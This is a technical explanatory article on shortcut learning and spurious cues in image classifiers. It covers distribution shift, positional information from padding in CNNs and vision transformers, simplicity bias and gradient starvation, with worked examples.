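# Spurious cues, distribution shift and causal understanding in learned classifiers

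## The star and moon experiment, and the terms it needs

A classifier is a function, learned by a computer from labelled examples, that assigns each input to a category. Classifiers sort photographs by the animal in them, pick out chest X-rays that show pneumonia, and tell electrons from protons by the traces they leave in a detector. A classifier can reach high accuracy by using something incidental to the category, such as the grass that tends to surround cows, and then misclassify a cow on a beach. The grass is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in the training data, although nobody meant the label to track it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue, and so passes ordinary tests but fails when conditions change. The intended rule is the one the designer wanted the classifier to learn.

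People usually explain in causal terms why grass is a bad cue for recognizing cows. Being a cow has much to do with having a cow's shape and little to do with standing in a field, so the shape seems causally closer to the label. "Causally closer" has no standard definition, and it is an open question whether anyone can define it exactly enough to test a successful classifier. A fair part of the difficulty shows up in a very small experiment with drawings of stars and moons.

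### What training minimises

Learning starts from a training set, a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) in which each x is an input and each y is its label. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, use a particle detector as their worked example. The input x is the list of energies that the sensors recorded, and the label y is 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. The detector is too complicated for anyone to write down the probabilities, so a simulator supplies the labelled examples. The task is to find a function f that gives the right label for new readings.

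A feature is any property of the input that a classifier's decision can depend on, such as a single pixel, the outline of an object, or the object's place in the frame. Physicists often use the word more narrowly, for the raw numbers in x, but the wider sense is more useful for pictures.

To compare candidate functions one needs a measure of error. The simplest is the zero-one loss L, which is 0 when f(x) = y and 1 otherwise. Its average over the training set is the empirical risk:

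R_emp(f) = (1/n) · [ L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ)) ]

With the zero-one loss, the empirical risk is the share of training examples that f gets wrong. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the function with the lowest empirical risk among those the learner can represent; the usual citation is Vapnik (1991), *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. The zero-one loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps from 0 to 1, which leaves a training algorithm no slope to follow. Engineers therefore train neural networks on a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which penalises a confident wrong answer more heavily than a hesitant one. They lower this loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how the average loss would change with each of the network's parameters and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces it.

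The designer cares about the expected loss, which is the average loss over the whole distribution P(X, Y) that produces inputs and labels. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) connects this to the empirical risk by assuming that the training pairs are independent draws from a single fixed but unknown distribution. If that holds, and the training set is large compared with the variety of functions the learner can choose from, a low empirical risk is good evidence of a low expected loss.

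The formula measures only whether each example is classified correctly, not why a feature goes with a label. A function that correctly classifies a cow from its outline therefore gets the same score as one that does so from the lawn.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, made this visible with a toy problem. They trained a standard neural network to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. The network had three layers, all fully connected, which means that every unit in a layer receives the output of every unit in the layer before it. In the training pictures the stars always appeared at the top right or the bottom left, and the moons always at the top left or the bottom right. (Neither "left" nor "top" predicts anything by itself in this arrangement. A rule that goes by position has to combine the two.)

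The researchers then tested the network on two new sets of pictures. One set kept the arrangement, and the network categorised it easily. In the other, position no longer went with category, and accuracy fell to chance. The shapes were as recognisable as before, so a network that had learned to go by shape would still have categorised them correctly, but this one had learned which corners go with which label.

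That behavior is consistent with the training set. Geirhos and colleagues list three rules that solve the problem as posed: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three fit the training pictures, so ERM does not favor any of them, and the pictures alone cannot show which one the designers had in mind. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account by three of the same researchers, concludes that there was never any reason to expect the network to prefer shape. Humans expect it to because they classify by shape themselves.

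Inductive bias is everything about a learner that makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the data equally well, and it determined which rule the network learned in this experiment. *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* traces one such preference to the standard training method, which can produce a shortcut even where the stable feature alone determines the label. The architecture also matters, though how much is less clear. The preprint of the star and moon paper claimed that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, while the published version by Geirhos and colleagues makes only the weaker claim that convolutions make position harder to use.

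Animal psychologists knew this problem as unintended cue learning long before anyone trained a neural network. Geirhos and colleagues retell an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for odour, the apparent colour discrimination disappeared. The parallel with the stars and moons is close, including how the experimenters found out, but the evidence for the story is thin. It rests on what Nicholas Rawlins told one of the paper's authors in the early 1990s and confirmed by email in 2019, and the paper cites no published report.

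A much more famous story, in which an army neural network meant to find tanks learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones, probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected versions that contradict one another on almost every detail and found no primary source. He traced the story to a question that computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled asking at a talk in the 1960s.

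### Four levels of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues use the toy problem to sort decision rules into four nested sets.

The widest set contains all possible rules, including useless ones. One useless rule is "answer 'star' whenever the picture contains a white pixel." It uses an uninformative feature, because moons contain white pixels too, so it gets every moon wrong.

That set includes the rules that classify the training pictures correctly. Some of these rules rely on accidental features of those particular pictures, called overfitting features, and so fail on new pictures of the same kind.

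A still smaller set of rules also succeeds on an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test, which uses new pictures from the same distribution as the training data. The rules based on shape, position and white pixels are all in this set, so we cannot distinguish them by their i.i.d. scores.

The innermost set holds the intended rule, which also works on out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) tests, where the examples come from a different distribution. Shortcuts are rules that pass the i.i.d. test but fail an o.o.d. one.

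Most benchmarks in machine learning have been i.i.d. tests, partly because researchers usually make them by shuffling one body of data and splitting it at random. Any incidental pattern in the training half then appears in the test half too. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST carefully mixed them so that both halves would look alike. Such shuffling discards information about what varies from one source to the next, which one would want in order to recognise a spurious cue. Data in nature does not come shuffled in this way. The paper cites the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani, who called the i.i.d. assumption "the big lie in machine learning".

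An o.o.d. test takes more thought, because data can differ in endless ways, most of them uninteresting. Geirhos and colleagues propose three conditions for a good one. The two distributions must differ clearly, whether or not a human could notice the difference. The test must have a well-defined intended answer, which rules out, for instance, training on photographs and testing on white noise. It should also be hard for current models.

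The middle condition matters most, and it exposes a limit of the taxonomy. If the stars and moons move but keep their sizes, the position rule fails but the white-pixel rule still works. If their sizes vary too, the white-pixel rule also fails. Passing one o.o.d. test therefore shows only that a classifier has not learned the particular shortcut that the test would catch. It may still not have learned the intended rule. In the published version, the intended solution has to do well on all "relevant" o.o.d. tests, and somebody has to decide which tests are relevant. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that which rule is intended is "in the eye of the beholder", and they think it is mostly impossible to write the intended rule down for complex problems. Their definition caught on as a working description, but *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026)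 reports that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

### Kinds of distribution shift

The two test sets in the star and moon experiment differ by a distribution shift, a difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of data met later. Write P for the training distribution and P′ for the later one. There is a shift whenever P(X, Y) ≠ P′(X, Y). That covers a great deal, so it helps to break the joint probability into factors, which one can do in two equivalent ways:

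P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

Here P(X) describes which inputs occur, P(Y) how common each label is, P(Y | X) which label goes with a given input, and P(X | Y) what the inputs with a given label look like. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, name one kind of shift for each of the four:

- covariate shift: P(X) ≠ P′(X)
- label shift: P(Y) ≠ P′(Y)
- conditional covariate shift: P(X | Y) ≠ P′(X | Y)
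- concept shift: P(Y | X) ≠ P′(Y | X)

Most writers also require a conditional distribution to stay the same. In covariate shift, this is usually P(Y | X). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. The pictures are darker and have less contrast, but the right label for any given picture doesn't change. In label shift, P(X | Y) stays the same. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, imagine a classifier trained on the ten decimal digits and then given only binary numbers. The digits 2 to 9 no longer appear, but the zeros and ones look the same as before.

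Concept shift is a change in which label is correct for a given input. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain patchy patterns on a chest X-ray that had counted as bacterial pneumonia, but that doctors might label COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020.

The terminology in the literature is inconsistent. González and colleagues call label shift "prior probability shift" and list seven other names for it. They also use "concept shift" only for cases in which both conditional distributions change, whereas Reddy and colleagues require only that P(Y | X) changes.

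Nor are the kinds as separate as a list makes them look. Take a method of reading the shape in a drawing that is right 95% of the time, for stars and moons alike, and suppose that half the drawings are stars. Then a reading of "star" is correct 95% of the time. Now let stars become rare, one drawing in ten, and change nothing else. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a drawing which reads as a star really is one becomes

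(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.14 ≈ 0.68

The method is as good as before, and the drawings of each kind look the same, but a reading of "star" is now much less trustworthy because the change in P(Y) has changed P(Y | X). This is why Duarte and colleagues warn that a classifier's probabilities need recalibration when it is used on data with a different mix of labels.

Which kind of shift did the star and moon network meet? Stars began to appear in corners where only moons had been, so P(X | Y) changed, and so did P(X). If X is the whole picture, P(Y | X) did not change, because a star is a star in any corner. By that reckoning it was an ordinary covariate shift. But put position alone in the place of X, and P(Y | X) collapsed from certainty to a coin toss, which makes it a concept shift. The description depends on which features one counts as the input, and a classifier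 that has come to rely on position is in effect living with the second description. (Even the first needs some care. The training set did not contain a single star at the top left, so it offered no direct evidence about what to call one. Arjovsky and colleagues make the general point that without prior knowledge there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the range of inputs its training covered.)

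### Two cues in numbers

In the experiment, shape and position both predicted the training labels perfectly. Real cues are imperfect, so ERM may favor one over the other. Suppose that position matches the label in 98% of the training pictures, while shape gives the right answer in 95% because some drawings are smudged. In a training set of 10,000 pictures, the position rule makes about 200 errors and the shape rule about 500. This difference is enough for ERM to select the position rule over the shape rule, without any particular bias in the learner.

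If the two cues err independently, the most accurate rule that combines them gives the same answers as the position rule. The cues disagree in 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.068 of the pictures. Position is right and shape wrong in 0.049 of all pictures, and the reverse holds in 0.019. Position is therefore right in about 72% of the disagreements, so the most accurate rule follows position whenever the cues disagree.

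Now let the match between position and label weaken while the smudging stays as it was.

| Position matches the label in | Accuracy of the position rule | Accuracy of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 98% of pictures (training) | 98% | 95% |
| 50% of pictures | 50% | 95% |
| 10% of pictures | 10% | 95% |

At 50%, position carries no information about the label, so the position rule is right only half the time. At 10%, it is wrong nine times out of ten. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes models that over-rely on a shortcut as doing no better than random guessing where the correlation is absent or reversed. This understates the problem for a reversed cue in a two-way choice, where such models do worse than random guessing.

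On an i.i.d. test, the position rule would beat the shape rule by three percentage points. If conditions change, it would trail by 45 or 85 points. Each source of pictures is an environment, meaning a setting with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one state. If just one new picture in sixteen comes from an environment where position predicts the label no better than chance, the two rules are equally accurate (0.98 − 0.48/16 = 0.95), and above that share the shape rule is more accurate. The training data cannot show how likely such an environment is. Nor can they guarantee that the shape rule will stay accurate, since the steady 95% in the last column is an assumption that would fail in an environment with more smudging.

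Arjovsky and colleagues ran an experiment of nearly this form with real images and a trained network. They took the MNIST digits and gave each a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. Colour agreed with the final label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of cases in the test environment. A network trained by ERM on the pooled data was 87.4% accurate in the training environments and 17.1% accurate in the test environment. The same kind of network, trained and tested on grey images, was 73.5% accurate in the training environments and 73.0% accurate in the test environment.

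Removing colour lowered the network's training accuracy by about 14 points and raised its test accuracy by 56. The ERM network's 17.1% is somewhat above the 10% that a rule based only on colour would score, so it made some use of the digits. But it classified mainly by colour, as the arithmetic of the two cues predicts for a network that minimises its average error.

### A graph of the same task

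Nothing so far has used the word "cause" in an exact sense, and two definitions are enough to do so. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. For the stars and moons, suppose that the experimenters first pick a category, that the category fixes the shape, and that it also fixes the choice of corners, by a rule of the experimenters' own making. Shape and position together produce the picture:

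category → shape → picture

category → position → picture

An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. If the experimenters toss coins to decide where each shape goes, they intervene on position. In the graph, this removes the arrow from category to position and leaves every other arrow in place. In equations, an intervention replaces the formula for one variable and leaves the rest unchanged. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a variable X₂ normally equals the target Y plus some noise, and an intervention fixes X₂ at a million. A predictor that puts any weight on X₂ then makes enormous errors, while a predictor that uses only X₁, a cause of Y, is as accurate as before.

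Controlling for position in the star and moon test is an intervention of this kind. It changes P(category | position) but not P(category | shape), so the relation between category and shape shows invariance, meaning that it stays the same when the environment changes or someone intervenes on a variable. This seems to be part of what people mean when they call shape the better feature. In the graph, however, shape is no closer to the category than position is, because each is one arrow away. If the labels instead came from a person who looked at finished drawings and wrote down what they showed, the arrow would run from shape to label, and position would correlate with the label only through the habits of whoever laid out the drawings.

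## How a network can read an object's position

The star and moon network could go by position because of its wiring. In a fully connected layer, every unit multiplies each pixel by a separate weight and adds up the results:

h = g(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N)

Here x₁ to x_N are the pixels, b is a constant, and g is a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero (a ReLU). Each pixel has its own weight, so a unit can treat the top left of a picture differently from the bottom right. Suppose the shapes are white on black, and a unit has a weight of +1 for every pixel in the top right and bottom left quarters and −1 for all the others. Its sum is positive for every training star and negative for every training moon, so this one unit solves the task without using shape. Shape is harder for such a network, because a star that moves a few pixels falls on different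 weights.

### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional layer uses the same few weights everywhere. They form a small grid, the filter or kernel, which slides across the picture. At each stop the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. For a single row of pixels x and a filter f with 2k + 1 weights, the output at place t is

y[t] = f[−k]·x[t+k] + … + f[0]·x[t] + … + f[k]·x[t−k]

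The filter's outputs form a new grid, called the feature map, with high values wherever its pattern occurs. A 5×5 filter has 25 weights however large the picture is, whereas a fully connected unit needs 50,176 for a greyscale picture of 224×224 pixels.

A layer that computes a function F is equivariant to translation if F(Tx) = T F(x), where T is a shift of the picture x. Shifting the input then shifts the output by the same amount. The layer is invariant if F(Tx) = F(x), so that the shift doesn't change the output. Convolution by itself gives only equivariance. If a star moves three pixels to the right, so does its peak in the feature map. To get invariance, many networks end with global pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average or its maximum, and the maximum is the same wherever in the map it occurs.

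Geirhos and colleagues ruled out the position shortcut for convolutional networks in their preprint because a network that convolves and then pools should have no access to position. That reasoning is sound for an infinite image, but not necessarily for real images, which have edges.

### What happens at the edge

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same image patch at the top left or the bottom right of a black picture and trained a network to tell the two positions apart. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5×5 filter, followed by a ReLU and global max pooling. It was right every time, whereas a translation-invariant network would have been right half the time.

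The explanation is how the layer handles the border, where part of the filter hangs over the edge. The usual solution is zero padding, which surrounds the picture with just enough zeros for the filter to be centred on every real pixel. Kayhan and van Gemert show the consequence with a single bright pixel. In a version of their example that is easy to work through by hand, the picture is 5×5 and is 0 everywhere except for one pixel with the value 1. The filter is 3×3, and its weights are all 0 except for a 1 in the bottom right corner.

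1. The filter outputs a 1 only when its bottom right weight lies on the bright pixel. Its centre is then one row above that pixel and one column to the left.
2. If the bright pixel is in the bottom right corner (row 5, column 5), this happens when the centre stops at row 4, column 4. The feature map contains a 1, and its maximum is 1.
3. If the bright pixel is in the top left corner (row 1, column 1), the centre would have to stop at row 0, column 0. That is in the padding, where the centre never stops. The feature map contains only zeros, and its maximum is 0.
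4. The pooled value is therefore 1 for bottom right and 0 for top left, and the final layer needs only a threshold.

Pooling discarded the peak's location, as it should, but whether there was a peak already depended on the pixel's position. A filter can also make the peak depend on the position of a whole bright patch if its other weights are negative. It then responds only at the patch's top left corner, and that response is lost when the patch is in the top left of the picture.

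A filter may not apply all its weights to pixels near the edge of a picture. With ordinary zero padding, a 5×5 filter applies all 25 weights to a pixel in the middle but only 9 to a corner pixel. Without padding, it applies only one to the corner pixel. Kayhan and van Gemert discuss two ways to correct this. Full convolution adds enough zeros around the picture for every weight to pass over every pixel. Circular padding fills the border with pixels from the opposite side of the picture. In the example above, both methods recover the missing 1.

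They tested these options on a task much like the one with stars and moons. Each picture held a red block and a green block, and the label was the color of the block on the left. In the training pictures, both blocks were near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was. They then evaluated a four-layer convolutional network with global max pooling on two test sets, one with the same arrangement and one with the heights swapped.

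| Treatment of the border | Same arrangement | Heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The first two networks had learned to rely on height, so they were wrong nearly every time once the heights changed. The other two could not use height, so they had to learn the order of the colours, which they did imperfectly. Anyone who chose among the four by an i.i.d. test would have picked the network that did worst after the change.

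The effect is not confined to the area near the border, because every layer pads its input again and each output depends on a larger area of the picture as layers accumulate. Kayhan and van Gemert surrounded their pictures with black borders of increasing width, and a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network of medium size, could still distinguish the two positions when the border was 128 pixels wide. Networks of this kind usually take pictures 224 pixels across, in which no pixel is more than 112 from an edge. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) describes the same effect in image generators, where zeros from the padding distinguish edges and corners from the interior.

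A larger test also goes against the preprint's claim. In *DiagViB-6*, Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) generated pictures of handwritten digits in which they could vary position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture independently. When nothing correlated with shape, a ResNet-18 recognised it at least 99% of the time. When each shape appeared in only one position during training, the network used position instead, and it also used position in place of each of the other four properties when they were tied to position in the same way. The shape results still showed shortcut learning when the training set included six of the nine combinations of shape and position. A ResNet-50 with convolutional layers pretrained on photographs used position as a shortcut less often, so a network that can read position need not rely on it.

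### Position inside standard networks

These experiments rewarded the networks for using position. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, looked for it in networks that had learned only to classify photographs. They froze the weights of two of these, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and trained a small readout on their features. Whatever the photograph, the readout had to produce the same ramp, brightening steadily from one side to the other, which it could do only if the features at each spot carried some trace of where they were. The rank correlation between its output and the true ramp was 0.93 for ResNet-152 and 0.74 for VGG-16, against 0.01 for a readout that worked directly from the pixels. On entirely black pictures ResNet-152 reached 0.99, so the readout was not guessing from the contents of the scene. Without its zero padding, VGG-16 fell from 0.74 to 0.38.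 (The researchers kept weights that had been learned with padding, so part of the fall may simply reflect a damaged network.)

The two groups appear to disagree about which padding is safest. Islam and colleagues trained small networks with different kinds of padding and found position easiest to read with zeros (a correlation of about 0.41), harder with circular padding (0.30), and hardest with no padding (0.20). Kayhan and van Gemert had found that a network without padding exploited position most. Their remedy was a wider frame of zeros, but Islam and colleagues found that this made position easier to read.

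The papers were probably measuring different things. Without padding, a pattern near the edge can drop out of the feature map, so its position can affect even a classifier that pools. But the remaining values all come from real pixels, with no zeros to mark the border. With full convolution, the strongest response survives wherever the pattern is, but the added zeros detectably change the values around the edge of the map. Full convolution can therefore keep position from affecting a pooled classifier while leaving position information in the map for a later layer to use.

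Position information is sometimes useful. On a benchmark of street scenes, where the task is to label every pixel, Islam and colleagues measured a score of 74.0 with zero padding and 69.1 without padding. For recognising textures, which look much the same anywhere in a picture, padding with a mirror image of the border worked better than padding with zeros.

Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, in *Padding Aware Neurons*, estimated how much of a network responds to padding. They recorded each filter's outputs along the four borders and in the centre, and scored the difference between the two distributions from 0 to 1. Ordinary edge detectors would also score highly, because zero padding creates an edge, so they also required a filter's border outputs to differ from its most extreme central outputs. With a threshold of 0.5 on both comparisons, they counted 81 padding-aware filters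 in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet, or roughly 2% of the filters examined. These counts depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.4, ResNet-50 has 193.

The researchers then switched those 81 filters to mirror padding. The average probability that ResNet-50 assigned to "cheetah" rose by 10%, and the average for "drum" fell by 9%. Changing 81 randomly chosen filters had much less effect. The predicted class changed in only 67 of the 5,000 test pictures whose outputs changed most. Padding in this network therefore affects the confidence of many predictions but rarely changes the predicted class.

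Position can enter a network through downsampling as well as padding. Many layers keep only every second value of a feature map, so a one-pixel shift changes which values are kept. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) lists this distortion, called aliasing, among the known reasons why convolutional networks are not truly equivariant, and adds some common normalisation layers to the list.

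### Transformers and vision-language models

Many current vision systems use transformers in place of convolution. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combines information across tokens through a weighted averaging called attention. Attention doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so designers deliberately add a positional encoding that marks where each patch came from. The important question is how much of this position information remains in the features.

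In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) measured this on 100 microscope images of materials, chosen because each looks much the same from one side to the other. They fitted a linear formula on about 2.5% of the patches to predict a patch's coordinates from its features, then scored it on the rest by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction. DINOv3, a widely used model trained without labels, scored 0.97, and the small version of its predecessor, DINOv2, scored 0.86. A transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 0.07, and CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, scored 0.12. *AutoRASOR* (2026) also found positional bias in DINOv3 on microscope images, with stronger bias in the later layers.

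The result for DINOv3 is surprising because its position encoding, RoPE, represents only the distances between patches, and the model's developers chose it partly to keep position out of the features. Pawlowsky and colleagues therefore trained a single attention layer to turn fixed random input into a grid of coordinates. The layer succeeded with RoPE but failed with ALiBi, which merely weakens attention between distant patches. When they retrained DINOv2 and DINOv3 with ALiBi, the linear formula could no longer predict coordinates.

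The researchers trained a classifier on these features to label the materials in battery electrodes from a few marked pixels. With DINOv2's features, the classifier used the position information from the pretrained model as a shortcut, and missed whole classes of material in the centre or at the bottom of the image. With the ALiBi versions, its labels were much more even.

CLIP's accuracy depends on an object's position, though its low score might suggest otherwise. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models of the CLIP family on photographs of an object on, beside or under a piece of furniture. The models had to choose the caption that named both things, and all 17 did worse when the object was off-centre. The smallest drop was from 94.2% to 76.7%, and the largest from 89.5% to 33.5%. An object under a table differs from one on top of it in more than position,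 so the researchers also pasted objects of fixed size into a grid, and the gap remained. In the CLIP models they examined more closely, the features of individual patches still contained information about the off-centre object, but that information was lost when the model combined the features into one summary of the picture.

Accuracy can also vary with an object's position in models that answer questions about pictures. In *CIVET*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) placed a star, circle, triangle or square in each of the 81 cells of a grid and asked models to name its shape. LLaVA-NeXT 13B was right 97% of the time overall, but only 83% and 90% in the two top corners. Molmo, another model in the study, scored 100%, so the weakness is not inevitable.

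In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) placed each of 10,000 photographs in every cell of a 3×3 grid in turn, filled the other eight cells with unrelated pictures, and asked models whether any of the nine matched a caption. Accuracy ranged from 66% to 78% across the cells for LLaVA-v1.6, from 68% to 76% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 80% to 84% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The right answer was always yes, so these figures show how often a model found the picture but don't measure false alarms. Zhu and colleagues attribute this variation to the language model, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it, because the part that processes the image matched pictures to captions about equally well in all nine cells. But that check used a single picture on a white background, which is an easier task than finding one among nine.

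Uneven accuracy shows that position affects what these models compute, but it is not itself a shortcut, because the models were not using position to predict a label. The effect often comes from a design choice made for another reason. Designers use zero padding to keep feature maps the same size, and one-way attention because it suits a model that writes text from left to right. They could easily adopt either without considering that it helps determine which cues the network can use.

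## Why training settles on one cue and not another

A network's architecture rules out some features but usually leaves several it could learn, and training settles on one or a few of them. Which ones it settles on depends first on whether the spurious cue carries information about the label that the intended feature lacks.

### When the spurious cue adds information

In the earlier two-cue example, position was right in 98% of the training pictures and shape in 95%. Each cue takes the value +1 or −1, according to the label it points to. Logistic regression is the linear classifier that minimises cross-entropy. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that if the cues err independently and data are unlimited, it gives each cue a weight of ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is the share of pictures in which that cue is right. The weights are 3.89 for position and 2.94 for shape. The classifier adds up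 the weighted cues, so position decides the label whenever the two disagree.

More data from the same distribution or a better optimiser would not stop the classifier from following position, because following position produces fewer errors on that distribution. The same is true of the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, where colour predicted the training labels better than the digit did. To get a classifier that relies on the digit, one has to change the data or the objective and accept a lower i.i.d. score.

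It is harder to explain why networks use a spurious cue when the intended feature already determines the label. A standard example is classifying whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, have blond hair. Gender is correlated with hair colour in the data but adds no information once the hair is visible. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a ResNet-50 on this task by ERM and got 94.6% accuracy overall, but only 40.4% on blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training pictures. An ideal learner with unlimited data would not need gender, so the explanation must lie in how training works on finite data.

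### Simple features first

One possible explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. The simplest features need only one straight cut to separate the classes. If the classes alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four pieces.

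Researchers trained networks on data in which one feature separated the classes with a single cut, while each of 249 others separated them into five bands. Each of the 250 features was enough to determine the label. To find out which ones a network used, the researchers shuffled the values of some features among the test examples. Shuffling all 249 complex features did not change how well the network ranked the two classes, but shuffling the simple one reduced its ranking to chance.

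The same pattern appeared with images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and a 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard convolutional networks classified the combined images using only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle photographs alone.

The bias toward simple features was strong enough to lower accuracy even on an i.i.d. test. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each complex feature always did. The networks scored about 95%. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

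These datasets are artificial because researchers lacked a general definition of a feature and so used data in which the features were obvious, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. For simplicity bias to produce shortcuts, spurious cues must also tend to be simpler than intended features, which Shah and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis.

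How simple a cue is also depends on how the input is described. A classifier that receives the coordinates of a star or moon needs more than one cut to tell the corners apart, while one that receives the pixels needs only a single weighted sum. A single weighted sum can also measure size by counting white pixels. The number of pieces can therefore explain why the star and moon network didn't use shape, but not why it used position instead of size.

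### Fading gradients

A network that learns the simple feature first often doesn't learn the others later, and gradient starvation is one explanation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

The mechanism follows from the shape of the cross-entropy loss. With the two labels coded as +1 and −1, the margin m is the label times the classifier's score. It is positive when the answer is right, and large when the answer is also confident. The loss is ln(1 + e^−m), and its gradient with respect to the score has magnitude 1/(1 + e^m). That is 0.5 when m = 0, about 0.018 when m = 4, and about 0.00005 when m = 10. Once the classifier can use one feature to classify an example correctly and confidently, that example has almost no further influence on training,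 so the classifier learns little from the example's other features.

Pezeshki and colleagues say that feature i starves feature j if strengthening i in the data lowers the trained network's response to j. They prove that this happens in networks wide enough to behave as linear functions of their parameters, when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled. They also show it in a small experiment with two classes of points on a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When they shifted the points just enough to open a narrow gap, the network learned an almost straight boundary through the gap and ignored the vertical axis.

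Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large scores so that examples keep some influence on training. On CelebA it raised accuracy on blond men from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered overall accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. On the coloured digits it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, but the researchers had tuned the method on the test environment. The network still used colour. When it was shown coloured pictures with the digits removed, it followed colour as closely as the ERM network did. But it had also learned the digits and was less confident about colour, so the digits usually determined its answer when both were present.

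### The same effect with two weights

A classifier with only two features can be solved exactly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analyse a task of this kind in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Let shape x₁ always equal the label y, and let position x₂ equal y in 90% of the training pictures and −y in the other 10%. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. The loss is e^−m, where m is y times the score. This loss behaves like cross-entropy once the answers are right and is easier to solve.

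1. The margin is u = w₁ + w₂ when position matches the label, and v = w₁ − w₂ in the exceptions. The average loss is 0.9e^−u + 0.1e^−v.
2. Gradient descent in very small steps changes the weights at the rates dw₁/dt = 0.9e^−u + 0.1e^−v and dw₂/dt = 0.9e^−u − 0.1e^−v. At the start these are 1.0 and 0.8, so position gains weight almost as fast as shape.
3. Adding and subtracting the two rates gives du/dt = 1.8e^−u and dv/dt = 0.2e^−v. The solutions are u = ln(1 + 1.8t) and v = ln(1 + 0.2t).
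4. The weights are then w₁ = (u + v)/2 and w₂ = (u − v)/2.

| Training time t | Weight on shape | Weight on position | Position as a share of shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 70% |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 46% |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 8% |

The weight on position rises towards ½ ln 9, or about 1.10. Its relative importance shrinks only because the weight on shape keeps growing, with the logarithm of time. The weight on position is a tenth of the weight on shape at about t = 100,000, and a twentieth at about t = 6 billion.

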